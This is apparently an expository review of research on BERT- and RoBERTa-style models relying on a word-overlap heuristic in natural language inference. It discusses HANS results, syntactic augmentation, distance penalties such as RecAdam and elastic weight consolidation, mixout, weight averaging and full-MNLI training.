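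BERT's results on another pair of withheld templates suggest that its successes may overstate what it learned. It correctly rejected every inference from sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" to "The senators ran". But it also rejected 97% of the valid inferences from sentences such as "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" to "The banker ran". It had apparently learned to reject inferences to clauses in that position, whichever word introduced them.

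In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added far fewer examples, and only one construction at a time. They swapped the subject and object of MNLI hypotheses, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", labelled non-entailment. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MNLI and trained BERT-base 15 times at each size. The unaugmented baseline is an average of 100 runs.

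| HANS pairs | MNLI only | + 101 pairs | + 405 pairs | + 1,215 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, contradicting | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| – subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| – relative clauses | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| – passives | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Lexical overlap, supporting | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, contradicting | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
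| Constituent, contradicting | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| All of HANS | 57% | 60% | 63% | 62% |

Adding about 400 pairs, 0.1% of the training data, changed the model's answers even on constructions that the added pairs did not contain. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not help, so the model needed examples in which word order mattered. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had abstract syntactic representations and that the added pairs taught it to use them.

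The improvement on relative clauses supports them, because a model that had learned only to reject swapped nouns would not reject "The banker called the tourists" after "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", where the nouns are in the same order.

Accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 96% to 77%, which weakens the conclusion and explains why overall accuracy on HANS rose by only 5 points. On the lexical overlap part, $d'$ rose from about 1.2 to 1.35, a small gain compared with the 45-point improvement on contradicting pairs. Much of that improvement came from the model predicting non-entailment more often in general.

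The clearest sign of a new shortcut is in the results on passives. After the largest additions of training pairs, BERT answered "entailment" for 67% of the passives where that was right and for 87% of those where it was wrong. In a valid passive inference, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", the two nouns change places. The added pairs had taught BERT to reject that change. Min and colleagues instead attribute the poor results on passives to a possible gap in what BERT learned from pretraining.

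Methods that change the training procedure rather than the data can involve a similar trade-off. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) first trains a deliberately biased model, then trains the main model on what the biased one gets wrong. It reports better F1 on non-entailment with little loss on entailment. But Min and colleagues list the method's accuracy on supporting lexical overlap pairs as 77%, against 96% for ordinary training. F1 on entailment falls less than accuracy because it also rises when the model wrongly predicts entailment less often. Product of experts, another method in the same comparison, lost only 2 points on the supporting pairs while raising accuracy on contradicting lexical overlap pairs from 28% to 62%.

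All of this added training happened alongside MNLI, so forgetting remains a possible explanation, because the counterexamples might have preserved knowledge that would otherwise have degraded. An experiment by Rajaee and colleagues gives stronger evidence because it started with a model that had already finished training on MNLI. They continued training it on about 66,000 "forgettable" MNLI pairs, which a simple word-averaging model had either never learned or had learned and then forgotten. BERT's accuracy rose from 29% to 56% on HANS pairs that contradict the heuristics, and fell from 98.5% to 92% on pairs that support them.

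Removing the non-entailed pairs with complete overlap from the 66,000 pairs made little difference, so the model did not need counterexamples to become less reliant on the heuristic. Its $d'$ stayed at about 1.6, which means it was no better at separating entailed from non-entailed pairs than before. It had become less likely to answer "entailment", and it already had the ability it then showed on contradicting pairs when its ordinary training ended.

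These models were all trained on the full MNLI dataset. In the few-shot setting, Rajaee and colleagues report that balancing the training examples by word overlap partly prevents the bias. This is expected if models learn the heuristic from partial overlap, because a balanced sample breaks the link between the number of matching words and the label. But balancing does not add the examples of complete overlap that would teach a model when the answer depends on grammar.

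## Penalizing distance from the pretrained weights

If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples erases grammatical knowledge, keeping the weights close to their pretrained values should preserve some of it. Utama and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the weights' squared distance from those values. At K = 512, the penalty recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to ordinary fine-tuning on HANS, and about a third on the other two challenge sets. It lowered in-distribution scores by at most 1.6 points.

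The penalty is a simplified form of elastic weight consolidation, a method for training one network on several tasks in turn. The full method estimates how much each weight matters to the earlier task. The simplified version omits this estimate, which limits what the result can show about forgetting.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, considered a network that learns task A and then task B. If it trains only on B, training moves the weights in whatever direction lowers B's loss, and performance on A collapses. But a large network has many weight settings that do equally well on a task, so there is probably a good solution for B close to the one it already has for A.

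To find that solution, they treat training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data. If the data consist of two independent parts, $D_A$ and $D_B$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) - \log p(D_B).$$

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B, and the last term does not depend on the weights. The middle term contains everything the network learned from task A, so a penalty that approximates it can replace the old data.

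Nobody can compute the middle term exactly for a large network. But the weights $\theta^*$ that the network reached on task A lie near its maximum, where the slope is zero. Close to that point, curvature is what matters:

$$-\log p(\theta \mid D_A) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta - \theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, with one entry for every pair of weights. BERT-large has about 340 million weights, so its matrix would have about $10^{17}$ entries. Kirkpatrick and colleagues keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight, and estimate it with the Fisher information $F_i$. This is the average squared derivative, with respect to weight $i$, of the log-probability that the network assigns to the right answers. It is large when a small change in the weight changes the network's predictions a lot. The loss for task B becomes

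$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2} F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Each penalty works like a spring that pulls a weight back to its old value, and the springs are stiffer on weights that matter more to task A. If $F$ is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another, moving the first costs 100 times as much as moving the second by the same distance.

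Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by applying a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image. Ordinary training on a second task sharply reduced accuracy on the first. An equal penalty on every weight protected the first task much better, but the network could no longer learn the second one well. Scaling the penalty by Fisher information let the network learn the second task without forgetting the first.

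Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original study on shuffled and rotated digits in a paper with the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They also found much less forgetting than with ordinary training, but slightly less efficient learning of new tasks.

### Dropping the importance estimates

Estimating $F_i$ requires data from the first task. For a language model the first task is pretraining, and its data are often unavailable or too large to process again. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, avoid the problem by assuming that the Fisher information does not depend on the weight. Every $F_i$ then becomes the same number $F$. If $N$ is the number of pretraining observations, the penalty simplifies to

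$$\tfrac{1}{2} N \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2} N F \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\gamma \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

The result is a plain squared distance with one coefficient, $\gamma$. In theory $\gamma$ is the product $NF$, but in practice the researcher picks a value. Chen and colleagues set it to 5,000, as did Utama and colleagues.

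This is the equal penalty that kept the digit network from learning its second task. It may do less harm in fine-tuning because the two tasks are more similar. A network that has learned one shuffle of the pixels must learn to read its input in a new way for the next, while a model that already processes English may need only small changes to answer NLI questions. Chen and colleagues also relax the penalty as training goes on, so the model can fit the new task towards the end.

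They also changed how the optimizer applies the penalty. Adam, the usual optimizer for these models, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients. If the penalty were part of the loss, Adam would divide it too, and the penalty would pull less on weights with large gradients. Their version, RecAdam, applies the penalty separately, so every weight returns towards its pretrained value at the same rate.

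On the GLUE benchmark, RecAdam raised BERT-base's average score by 1.1 points over ordinary fine-tuning, and by 1.7 points on tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples. On MNLI, accuracy rose only from 84.8% to 85.3%. These are all in-distribution scores. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting by the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, which the penalty reduces, so their experiments do not show which knowledge the model kept.

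### The full loss and its schedule

Utama and colleagues applied RecAdam to few-shot prompt-based fine-tuning. Their loss is

$$L_{\text{rFT}} = \alpha\, L_{\text{FT}} + (1 - \alpha)\,\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $L_{\text{FT}}$ is the ordinary loss on the labelled examples, $\theta_i^*$ are the pretrained weights, and $\lambda$ is 5,000. The factor $\alpha$ rises during training, which shifts the emphasis from staying close to the pretrained weights to fitting the examples. At step $t$ it is

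$$\alpha(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

with $k = 0.01$ and $t_0$ set at 60% of the total number of steps. So $\alpha$ always reaches 0.5 at the 60% mark, but how far it gets from 0.5 on either side depends on the length of the run. The values below follow from the formula and do not appear in the paper.

| Share of training completed | 100 steps | 300 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
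| 0% | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.002 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

Over 1,000 steps the schedule works as intended, with the penalty dominating at first and almost vanishing by the end. Over 100 steps $\alpha$ rises only from 0.35 to 0.60, so the model trains on a nearly constant mixture of the two terms. The penalty's weight relative to the NLI loss is about 37 times as large at the end of the 100-step run as at the end of the 1,000-step run. Chen and colleagues chose $k$ from values between 0.05 and 1. Even the smallest of these raises $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.95 in about 120 steps, while $k = 0.01$ takes about 590.

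The penalty's effect also depends on the learning rate, which is 0.00001. If the learning rate scales the penalty as it does ordinary updates, each step removes $0.00001 \times 5{,}000 = 5\%$ of a weight's distance from its pretrained value, multiplied by $1 - \alpha$. That is about 0.1% per step at the end of the 1,000-step run and 2% at the end of the 100-step run.

The penalty does not necessarily keep a short run proportionally closer to the pretrained model than a long one, though. Suppose training pushes a weight in the same direction at every step, with a constant learning rate. In both the 100-step and the 1,000-step run, the weight ends about a fifth as far from its pretrained value as it would without the penalty. Most of this movement happens in the last 300 steps of the 1,000-step run, when the model trains on the examples almost freely, whereas the penalty constrains the weight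 throughout the 100-step run.

### Results at K = 512

Utama and colleagues compared the penalty with ordinary prompt-based fine-tuning and with freezing the first 6, 12 or 18 of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers at their pretrained weights. The scores are again medians over five training samples, and those for Quora Question Pairs and PAWS are F1 scores.

| Test | Zero-shot | Ordinary fine-tuning | With penalty | 6 layers frozen | 12 layers frozen | 18 layers frozen |
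|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 51.1% | 84.3% | 82.7% | 84.2% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| HANS | 62.6% | 54.8% | 60.2% | 52.9% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Quora Question Pairs | 35.4% | 82.1% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 81.9% | 78.6% |
| PAWS | 51.8% | 29.6% | 37.1% | 32.7% | 35.3% | 35.6% |
| SNLI | 49.7% | 88.1% | 87.6% | 87.9% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Scramble Test | 64.7% | 50.1% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 45.3% |

The penalty raises all three challenge scores, by 5.4 points on HANS, 7.5 on PAWS and 5.3 on the Scramble Test. It lowers scores by 1.6 points on MNLI, 0.6 on Quora Question Pairs and 0.5 on SNLI. Dividing each gain by the drop from the zero-shot score to the ordinary fine-tuned score gives the share of that drop the penalty recovers.

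| Challenge set | Lost in ordinary fine-tuning | Regained with penalty | Share regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 7.8 points | 5.4 points | 69% |
| PAWS | 22.2 points | 7.5 points | 34% |
| Scramble Test | 14.6 points | 5.3 points | 36% |

So the penalty reduces the effect without preventing it. The penalized model still scores below the untrained one on every challenge set, and on the Scramble Test it is only about 5 points above chance. The HANS share is the highest partly because HANS had the smallest total loss. That total also obscures much larger changes on the two halves of HANS, and Utama and colleagues do not report numerical scores for the penalized model on each half at K = 512.

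A model that trained less would also stay closer to its zero-shot scores, so some gain on HANS and some loss on MNLI would be unsurprising. But the penalized model makes a good tradeoff, keeping 95% of the 33-point gain on MNLI while regaining 69% of the loss on HANS. Linear interpolation between the zero-shot and fine-tuned results gives about 55% on HANS for a model with 82.7% on MNLI, and the penalized model scores 60.2%. A better comparison would be an ordinary model that stopped training early, or trained with a lower learning rate, and reached the same MNLI accuracy.

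Freezing layers gives less consistent results than the penalty. With 18 frozen layers, HANS accuracy reaches 61.6%, close to the zero-shot score, but MNLI accuracy falls to 76.5% and the Scramble Test score falls to 45.3%, worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. With 6 or 12 frozen layers, HANS accuracy is slightly lower than without freezing. Freezing competes with the penalty only on duplicate questions, where freezing 12 layers raises the PAWS score by 5.7 points and lowers the in-distribution score by only 0.2 points.

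### Where the gain peaks

Across the other sample sizes, the penalty helped most on the lexical overlap part of HANS. Utama and colleagues found that the benefit was greatest at medium sample sizes, around K = 32, and then levelled off. The pattern was similar for SNLI and duplicate questions.

The schedule makes this peak hard to interpret, because larger samples also meant more training steps. With ten passes through the data, a model would take 120 steps at K = 32 and end with $\alpha$ at 0.62 by the formula, while at K = 512 it would take 1,920 steps and end with $\alpha$ above 0.999. The model with the smaller sample would train under the penalty to the end, while the other would train for a long stretch with almost no penalty. The peak at K = 32 could reflect the amount of data, the shape of the schedule or both. Setting $k$ in proportion to the length of the run would separate the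 two effects, since every run would then follow the same curve.

Utama and colleagues also report no results for other values of $\lambda$. Zero gives ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large value held to the end of training gives the zero-shot model, so testing values in between would show how HANS accuracy trades off against MNLI accuracy. They took their value of 5,000 from Chen and colleagues, who used it to train a different model, with a classifier head, on much larger training sets, so a better value for few-shot prompts may exist.

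### What the penalty protects

Utama and colleagues introduced the penalty to counter catastrophic forgetting, and the gains on three challenge sets fit that explanation. But the penalty restrains every change to the weights, so it makes it harder for the model to lose grammatical knowledge, learn the overlap cue, or become more inclined to answer "Yes". All the rival explanations for the drop in HANS performance therefore predict some improvement.

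A simplified calculation makes the problem clearer. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, studied the same squared-distance penalty, which they call L2-SP (SP for "starting point"), in image classification. Suppose that near its best solution the new task's loss is a bowl, with curvature $h$ in some direction. If $\theta^{\text{new}}$ is the best value for the new task alone, the penalized solution in that direction is

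$$\theta = \frac{h}{h + \lambda}\,\theta^{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{h + \lambda}\,\theta^*.$$

The weights go 90% of the way to the new task's solution when $h$ is nine times $\lambda$, but only 10% of the way when $h$ is a ninth of $\lambda$. So the plain penalty mainly prevents movement in directions that matter little to the new task. A direction that is very important for grammar gets no extra protection if it also strongly affects the MNLI loss.

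Fisher weights are meant to protect knowledge from pretraining, and the experiment left them out, so it did not specifically protect that knowledge. A run with Fisher weights would better test the forgetting explanation. If forgetting causes the fall in HANS accuracy, protecting the important parameters should recover more of that accuracy with the same loss of accuracy on MNLI. Utama and colleagues report no such run. The missing pretraining data may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since a researcher could estimate $F_i$ by masking words in a sample of similar text.

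The image results suggest the difference might be small. Li and colleagues pretrained a network on a large image collection, fine-tuned it on smaller ones, and then tested it again on the original collection without retraining. In each cell below, the first number is accuracy on the new task and the second is the change in accuracy on the old one, in points. Ordinary weight decay pulls the weights towards zero.

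| New task | Weight decay | Plain distance penalty | Fisher-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% / −24.1 | 84.2% / −5.3 | 84.0% / −4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% / −14.1 | 85.1% / −4.7 | 85.1% / −4.2 |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% / −15.4 | 83.5% / −4.2 | 83.3% / −3.6 |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% / −16.9 | 86.4% / −3.6 | 86.0% / −3.2 |

The plain penalty prevented most of the forgetting, and the Fisher weights reduced it by only about half a point more. If language models behave the same way, the plain penalty may preserve a good deal of pretrained knowledge even though it is not designed to target that knowledge. But the few-shot experiment has no direct measure of forgetting comparable to accuracy on the old task, such as a test of how well the fine-tuned model still predicts masked words.

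HANS accuracy is a poor substitute, because a stricter cut-off alone can raise it. Suppose, with an invented split, that the ordinary fine-tuned model answers "entailment" for 98% of supporting pairs and 88.4% of contradicting ones, which gives the observed accuracy of 54.8%. The distance $d'$ between the two groups is then about 0.86. A stricter cut-off with the same $d'$ would lower those rates to 92.6% and 72.2% and raise accuracy to 60.2%, which is what the penalized model scored. A model that stays closer to its pretrained weights may well be less confident, so fewer of its "Yes" probabilities would pass the 0.5 that the summing rule requires.

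The frozen-layer results also show that the fall in HANS accuracy does not require forgetting in the lower layers. With 12 layers frozen, the word vectors and the lower half of the network produce the same output as before training, yet HANS accuracy is 54.3%, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. The upper layers may discard the grammatical information they receive or give it too little weight, and the scores do not show which.

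### Other ways to stay near the pretrained weights

In the image experiments, freezing early layers improved ordinary fine-tuning considerably but never beat the distance penalty on its own. This resembles the NLI results, where the penalty was more reliable than freezing. A later study, *Non-binary deep transfer learning for image classification* (2021), found that the penalty helped on one of the same object collections but did worse than ordinary weight decay on datasets chosen to differ from the pretraining images. A strong pull towards the pretrained weights helps only if they are a good starting point for the task.

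Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, keep language models near their pretrained weights by a random method. At each training step mixout picks some of the network's units with probability $p$ and swaps their outgoing weights for the pretrained ones. The rest of the network must then work well in combination with pretrained parts. For a loss that curves upward everywhere, with curvature of at least $m$, Lee and colleagues prove that the average loss under mixout is at least

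$$L(\theta) + \frac{m\,p}{2(1-p)} \sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2,$$

so mixout acts like a distance penalty that grows stronger as $p$ approaches 1. Neural networks do not meet the condition exactly. The strength also depends on the curvature at the current weights, so it changes during training.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large 20 times on each of four small tasks. On RTE, a small NLI dataset, mean accuracy was 56.5% with the usual settings, between 51.5% and 57.0% with a distance penalty, and between 61.6% and 64.3% with mixout. The best run scored about 74% both with the usual settings and with mixout, so most of mixout's gain came from fewer runs failing outright. These are ordinary development scores, so they don't show whether the models that trained successfully rely on word overlap.

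One of their smaller experiments shows that keeping the weights close to their pretrained values does not guarantee that a network stays accurate on its original task. They trained a small network on one set of digit images and fine-tuned it on another. Mixout kept the weights closer to their starting point than dropout did, the standard method of randomly switching units off. With mixout, accuracy on the first set still fell from 99.2% to about 72%, regardless of $p$, and dropout did worse.

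A researcher can also leave training alone and average the weights afterwards. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call this WiSE-FT and combine the two models weight by weight:

$$\theta = (1 - a)\,\theta_{\text{zero-shot}} + a\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}},$$

with $a$ between 0 and 1. Averaging two unrelated networks usually gives a useless one, but it works here because fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and accuracy stays high along the line between the two models.

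Wortsman and colleagues faced a problem much like the one on HANS. CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, scored 76.2% zero-shot on the ImageNet photo collection and averaged 73.3% on five variants of it, such as sketches and unusual photographs. Training a new final layer on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy to 85.4% but lowered the average on the variants to 71.8%. Averaging the weights instead improved accuracy on the variants by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods and by 1 to 9 points over the zero-shot model, while ImageNet accuracy held steady or rose. They also report that averaging did better than regularization during training. The penalized RoBERTa-large, by contrast, never did better than its zero-shot version on a challenge set.

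Two of their observations apply directly to few-shot NLI. Small changes in settings had a large effect on robustness, and accuracy on the target data did not show which settings were best. In particular, a higher learning rate could raise target accuracy but sharply reduce accuracy on the variants. Utama and colleagues compared one penalized setting with one ordinary setting, which leaves many settings untested. Averaging would take little extra compute because it needs no further training, and a sweep over $a$ would trace the whole trade-off between MNLI and HANS for existing models.

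More recently, *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applied weight averaging to a generative language model for a different purpose. It averaged the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, after fine-tuning on mathematical reasoning. The averaged model combined the high single-attempt accuracy of late training checkpoints with the more varied answers of early ones, and reinforcement learning that started from it reached higher accuracy with less data. These tests measure whether a model solves more problems, so they do not show whether averaging would restore a model's sensitivity to word order.

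## Training on all of MNLI

The decline on HANS eventually reverses as the training set grows. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on all of MNLI. It classified 81.4% of the contradicting lexical overlap pairs correctly after one pass through the data and 92.4% after six. In the experiment by Utama and colleagues, the same pretrained model got less than 10% of them right at K = 512. Reliance on the heuristic therefore seems to rise over the first few hundred examples per label and to fall again at some point before the training set reaches its full size.

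### One pass and six passes

Bandel and colleagues used classifier-head fine-tuning. They trained each model six times with different random seeds, three times at a learning rate of 0.00002 and three at 0.00003, and reported medians. Their HANS scores cover only the lexical overlap part. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives $d'$, the distance in standard deviations between a model's scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs.

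| Model | Passes | MNLI | Supporting | Contradicting | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 0.1 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 0.1 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 0.8 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 1.4 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 2.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 3.8 |
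| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 4.1 |

MNLI accuracy barely reflects these changes. RoBERTa-base gains 1.2 points on MNLI and 67 points on the contradicting pairs between the first pass and the sixth. Stopping training when MNLI accuracy levelled off would leave a model that still follows the heuristic.

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by subtracting accuracy on contradicting pairs from accuracy on supporting ones. For BERT-base the difference falls from 93.7 points to 18.5, and they describe such models as abandoning the heuristic. But BERT-base's average accuracy across the two kinds of pairs rises only from 50.5% to 52.8%, and its $d'$ does not change, so it has mainly become less likely to answer "entailment". RoBERTa-base, by contrast, learns to reject most contradicting pairs while still accepting nearly all supporting ones.

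The BERT-base result is also lower than in other studies. After three passes through MNLI, all 100 BERT-base models in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* scored at least 93% on supporting lexical overlap pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, report 75.8% for BERT-base on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 23 points more than Bandel's figures imply. For RoBERTa-base, the two studies agree to within about a point (88.5% and 87.4%). Bandel and colleagues do not say how they turn three labels into two, and their description does not explain BERT-base's low score of 62.0% on supporting pairs, so the RoBERTa results are safer to build on.

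### What a single curve would need

Putting the RoBERTa-large results side by side gives the following picture.

| Training | MNLI | HANS, lexical overlap: supporting / contradicting | HANS, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with prompt (Utama and colleagues) | 51.1% | | 62.6% |
| K = 512, with prompt (Utama and colleagues) | 84.3% | 100% / below 10% | 54.8% |
| All of MNLI, one pass (Bandel and colleagues) | 87.8% | 99.8 / 81.4% | |
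| All of MNLI, six passes (Bandel and colleagues) | 89.3% | 99.6 / 92.4% | |
| All of MNLI, up to 20 passes (Tu and colleagues) | 89.1% | | 77.1% |

Besides using more data, the full-data studies used a classifier head instead of a prompt, and they trained with higher learning rates and larger batches than Utama and colleagues did.

However, the recovery probably did not come from the classifier head or the scoring rule. Utama and colleagues also trained models with classifier heads on small samples, and at K = 512 these too answered "entailment" for almost all overlapping pairs. If Bandel and colleagues used the top-label rule, rescoring their models with the stricter summing rule could only raise the 92.4%.

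The shape of the curve is much less certain than its direction, because the two sets of results don't cover training sizes between 1,536 and 392,702 pairs, a factor of 256. The turning point could lie anywhere in that range. It could also differ between models, since RoBERTa-base still follows the heuristic after a full pass through MNLI, while RoBERTa-large mostly does not.

A clean curve from K = 0 to all of MNLI would use one pretrained model, one training method and one scoring rule throughout. The method would have to be prompt-based, because a classifier head's scores are meaningless before training. In Utama and colleagues' runs, classifier-head models answered at random when trained on the smallest samples and gave very unstable results around K = 64. Each sample size would need several random samples, with several seeds for each sample. Scores on the two halves of HANS should be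 reported separately, along with AUC.

Training length would need its own control. One pass through MNLI in batches of 32 takes about 12,270 steps, compared with 192 steps at K = 512. Running every sample size twice, once with equal passes and once with equal steps, would separate the effect of sample size from that of training length. An approximation that takes less compute is to test one model repeatedly during its first pass through MNLI, when every batch is new and the number of steps determines how many examples the model has seen. But the learning rate changes during such a run and would be far from its final value at the early checkpoints.

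### How rare counterexamples come to matter

Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailed MNLI pairs whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise, while McCoy and colleagues count 261. The two groups probably used different rules for matching words, but by either count these pairs make up less than 0.2% of the data. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models overcome the word-overlap heuristic by generalizing from these few examples.

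They fine-tuned each model for up to 20 passes over the data, with five seeds, and kept the version that did best on ordinary MNLI pairs. BERT-base trained from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS, about chance. Pretrained BERT-base scored 62.5%, BERT-large 71.4%, RoBERTa-base 74.1% and RoBERTa-large 77.1%. The pretrained BERT-base score is well above the 53.8% that earlier work got with shorter training. The model's MNLI accuracy levelled off around the third pass, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

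To test their explanation, Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed pairs from MNLI before training, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell for every model as they removed more. With 6.4% of the data removed, most of the pretrained models were close to chance, though RoBERTa-large did slightly better. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not change HANS accuracy.

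But 6.4% of MNLI is about 25,000 pairs, so at that point the test had removed far more than the 727 pairs with complete overlap. The test shows that non-entailed pairs with high overlap matter as a group, including those whose hypothesis has a word or two that the premise lacks. This fits the result by Rajaee and colleagues, whose further training helped even without counterexamples with complete overlap. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports a similar gain from further training on minority examples. BERT became more accurate on HANS and slightly less accurate on MNLI, and the results differed little between the two shallow models used to pick out the examples.

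Tu and colleagues ran a narrower removal test on duplicate-question detection. They trained BERT-base on Quora Question Pairs and other datasets, with and without the 228 non-duplicate Quora pairs that had complete word overlap, out of about 364,000 Quora pairs. Removing those 228 pairs lowered accuracy on PAWS, the challenge set of scrambled questions, from 45.9% to 38.2%. Removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%.

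The loss function helps explain how so few examples can have an effect, and why the effect comes late. Suppose that early in training the model gives the right label a probability of 0.6 on ordinary pairs and 0.02 on 727 counterexamples (invented numbers). The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is then 0.51 on each ordinary pair and 3.9 on each counterexample, but there are so many ordinary pairs that the counterexamples contribute only 1.4% of the total. If the probability on ordinary pairs later rises to 0.99 while the counterexamples stay at 0.02, the loss on each ordinary pair drops to 0.01 and the counterexamples contribute about 42% of the total. Learning to handle them is then one of the few ways left to lower the loss by much.

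Tu and colleagues' training curves are consistent with this account. The training loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 passes to approach zero, much longer than the average loss. Accuracy on held-out pairs of this kind levelled off around the tenth pass, compared with the fifth for held-out pairs in general.

The recovery is uneven across the three heuristics. The models improve most on lexical overlap, which accounts for 85% of the 727 counterexamples. RoBERTa-base scored 88.5% on the lexical overlap part of HANS, 70.0% on the constituent part and 63.9% on the subsequence part. BERT-base scored 75.8%, 59.1% and 52.7% on the same parts. Bandel's 92.4% is therefore a score on the part of HANS where full training helps most. If RoBERTa-large gets nearly all supporting pairs right, its 77.1% on the whole test means it rejects only a little over half of the contradicting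 pairs, close to the 56.2% that Joshi and colleagues measured.

Scores on duplicate questions recover much less. Tu and colleagues counted 247 counterexamples in Quora Question Pairs, but RoBERTa-large scored only 39.5% on PAWS after training on the full set. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, six passes raised RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the contradicting PAWS pairs only from 19.0% to 23.9%. The best model they tried, ELECTRA-large, scored 56.6% on all of PAWS, below the roughly 72% that always answering "not a duplicate" would score.

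PAWS questions are harder to learn from than HANS examples. Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set. All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS, which comes from a handful of templates, but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, against 9.2 for HANS, and have deeper parse trees. The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on how difficult the distinction is, so the size of a training set alone is not enough to predict whether the heuristic will fade.

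### Why extra passes do not help a small sample

Training for longer greatly reduced reliance on the heuristic in the full-data experiments, but not in the few-shot control by Utama and colleagues. The number of counterexamples in the training data can explain both results. Even if MNLI contains 727 counterexamples, the larger count, a random sample at K = 32 usually includes none, and one at K = 512 includes about three.

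If the sample contains no counterexample to the word-overlap heuristic, training doesn't penalize the heuristic, so the model learns no more about it from 50 passes than from ten. At K = 512, a large model can memorize the labels of its few counterexamples without learning a rule that extends to HANS. In the full dataset, the model sees several hundred varied counterexamples and thousands more pairs that are nearly counterexamples.

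The full-data runs were also far longer, at about 73,600 steps for six passes through MNLI. The longest few-shot control at K = 512 took fewer than 2,000 steps, so it does not rule out a change later in training. A direct test would hold the sample at 1,536 pairs, replace 0, 10 or 50 of its non-entailed pairs with counterexamples from the rest of MNLI, and vary the number of passes. If the explanation is right, extra passes should help only in the samples with counterexamples.

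### Nine attention heads

In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) studied what changes inside a fine-tuned BERT when it stops following the heuristic. They trained BERT-base for five passes over MNLI and saw the pattern Tu and colleagues had described: MNLI accuracy levelled off early, while accuracy on some HANS pairs that contradict the heuristic rose much later. They focused on the four constructions where the model improved most.

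BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes its own attention weights. Bhaskar and colleagues searched for subnetworks, smaller sets of heads and other components that reproduce the full model's predictions. To remove a component, they replaced its output with its average output over the training data. They froze the model's weights and optimized only which components to keep. For each target subnetwork size, they ran the search 12 times with different random seeds.

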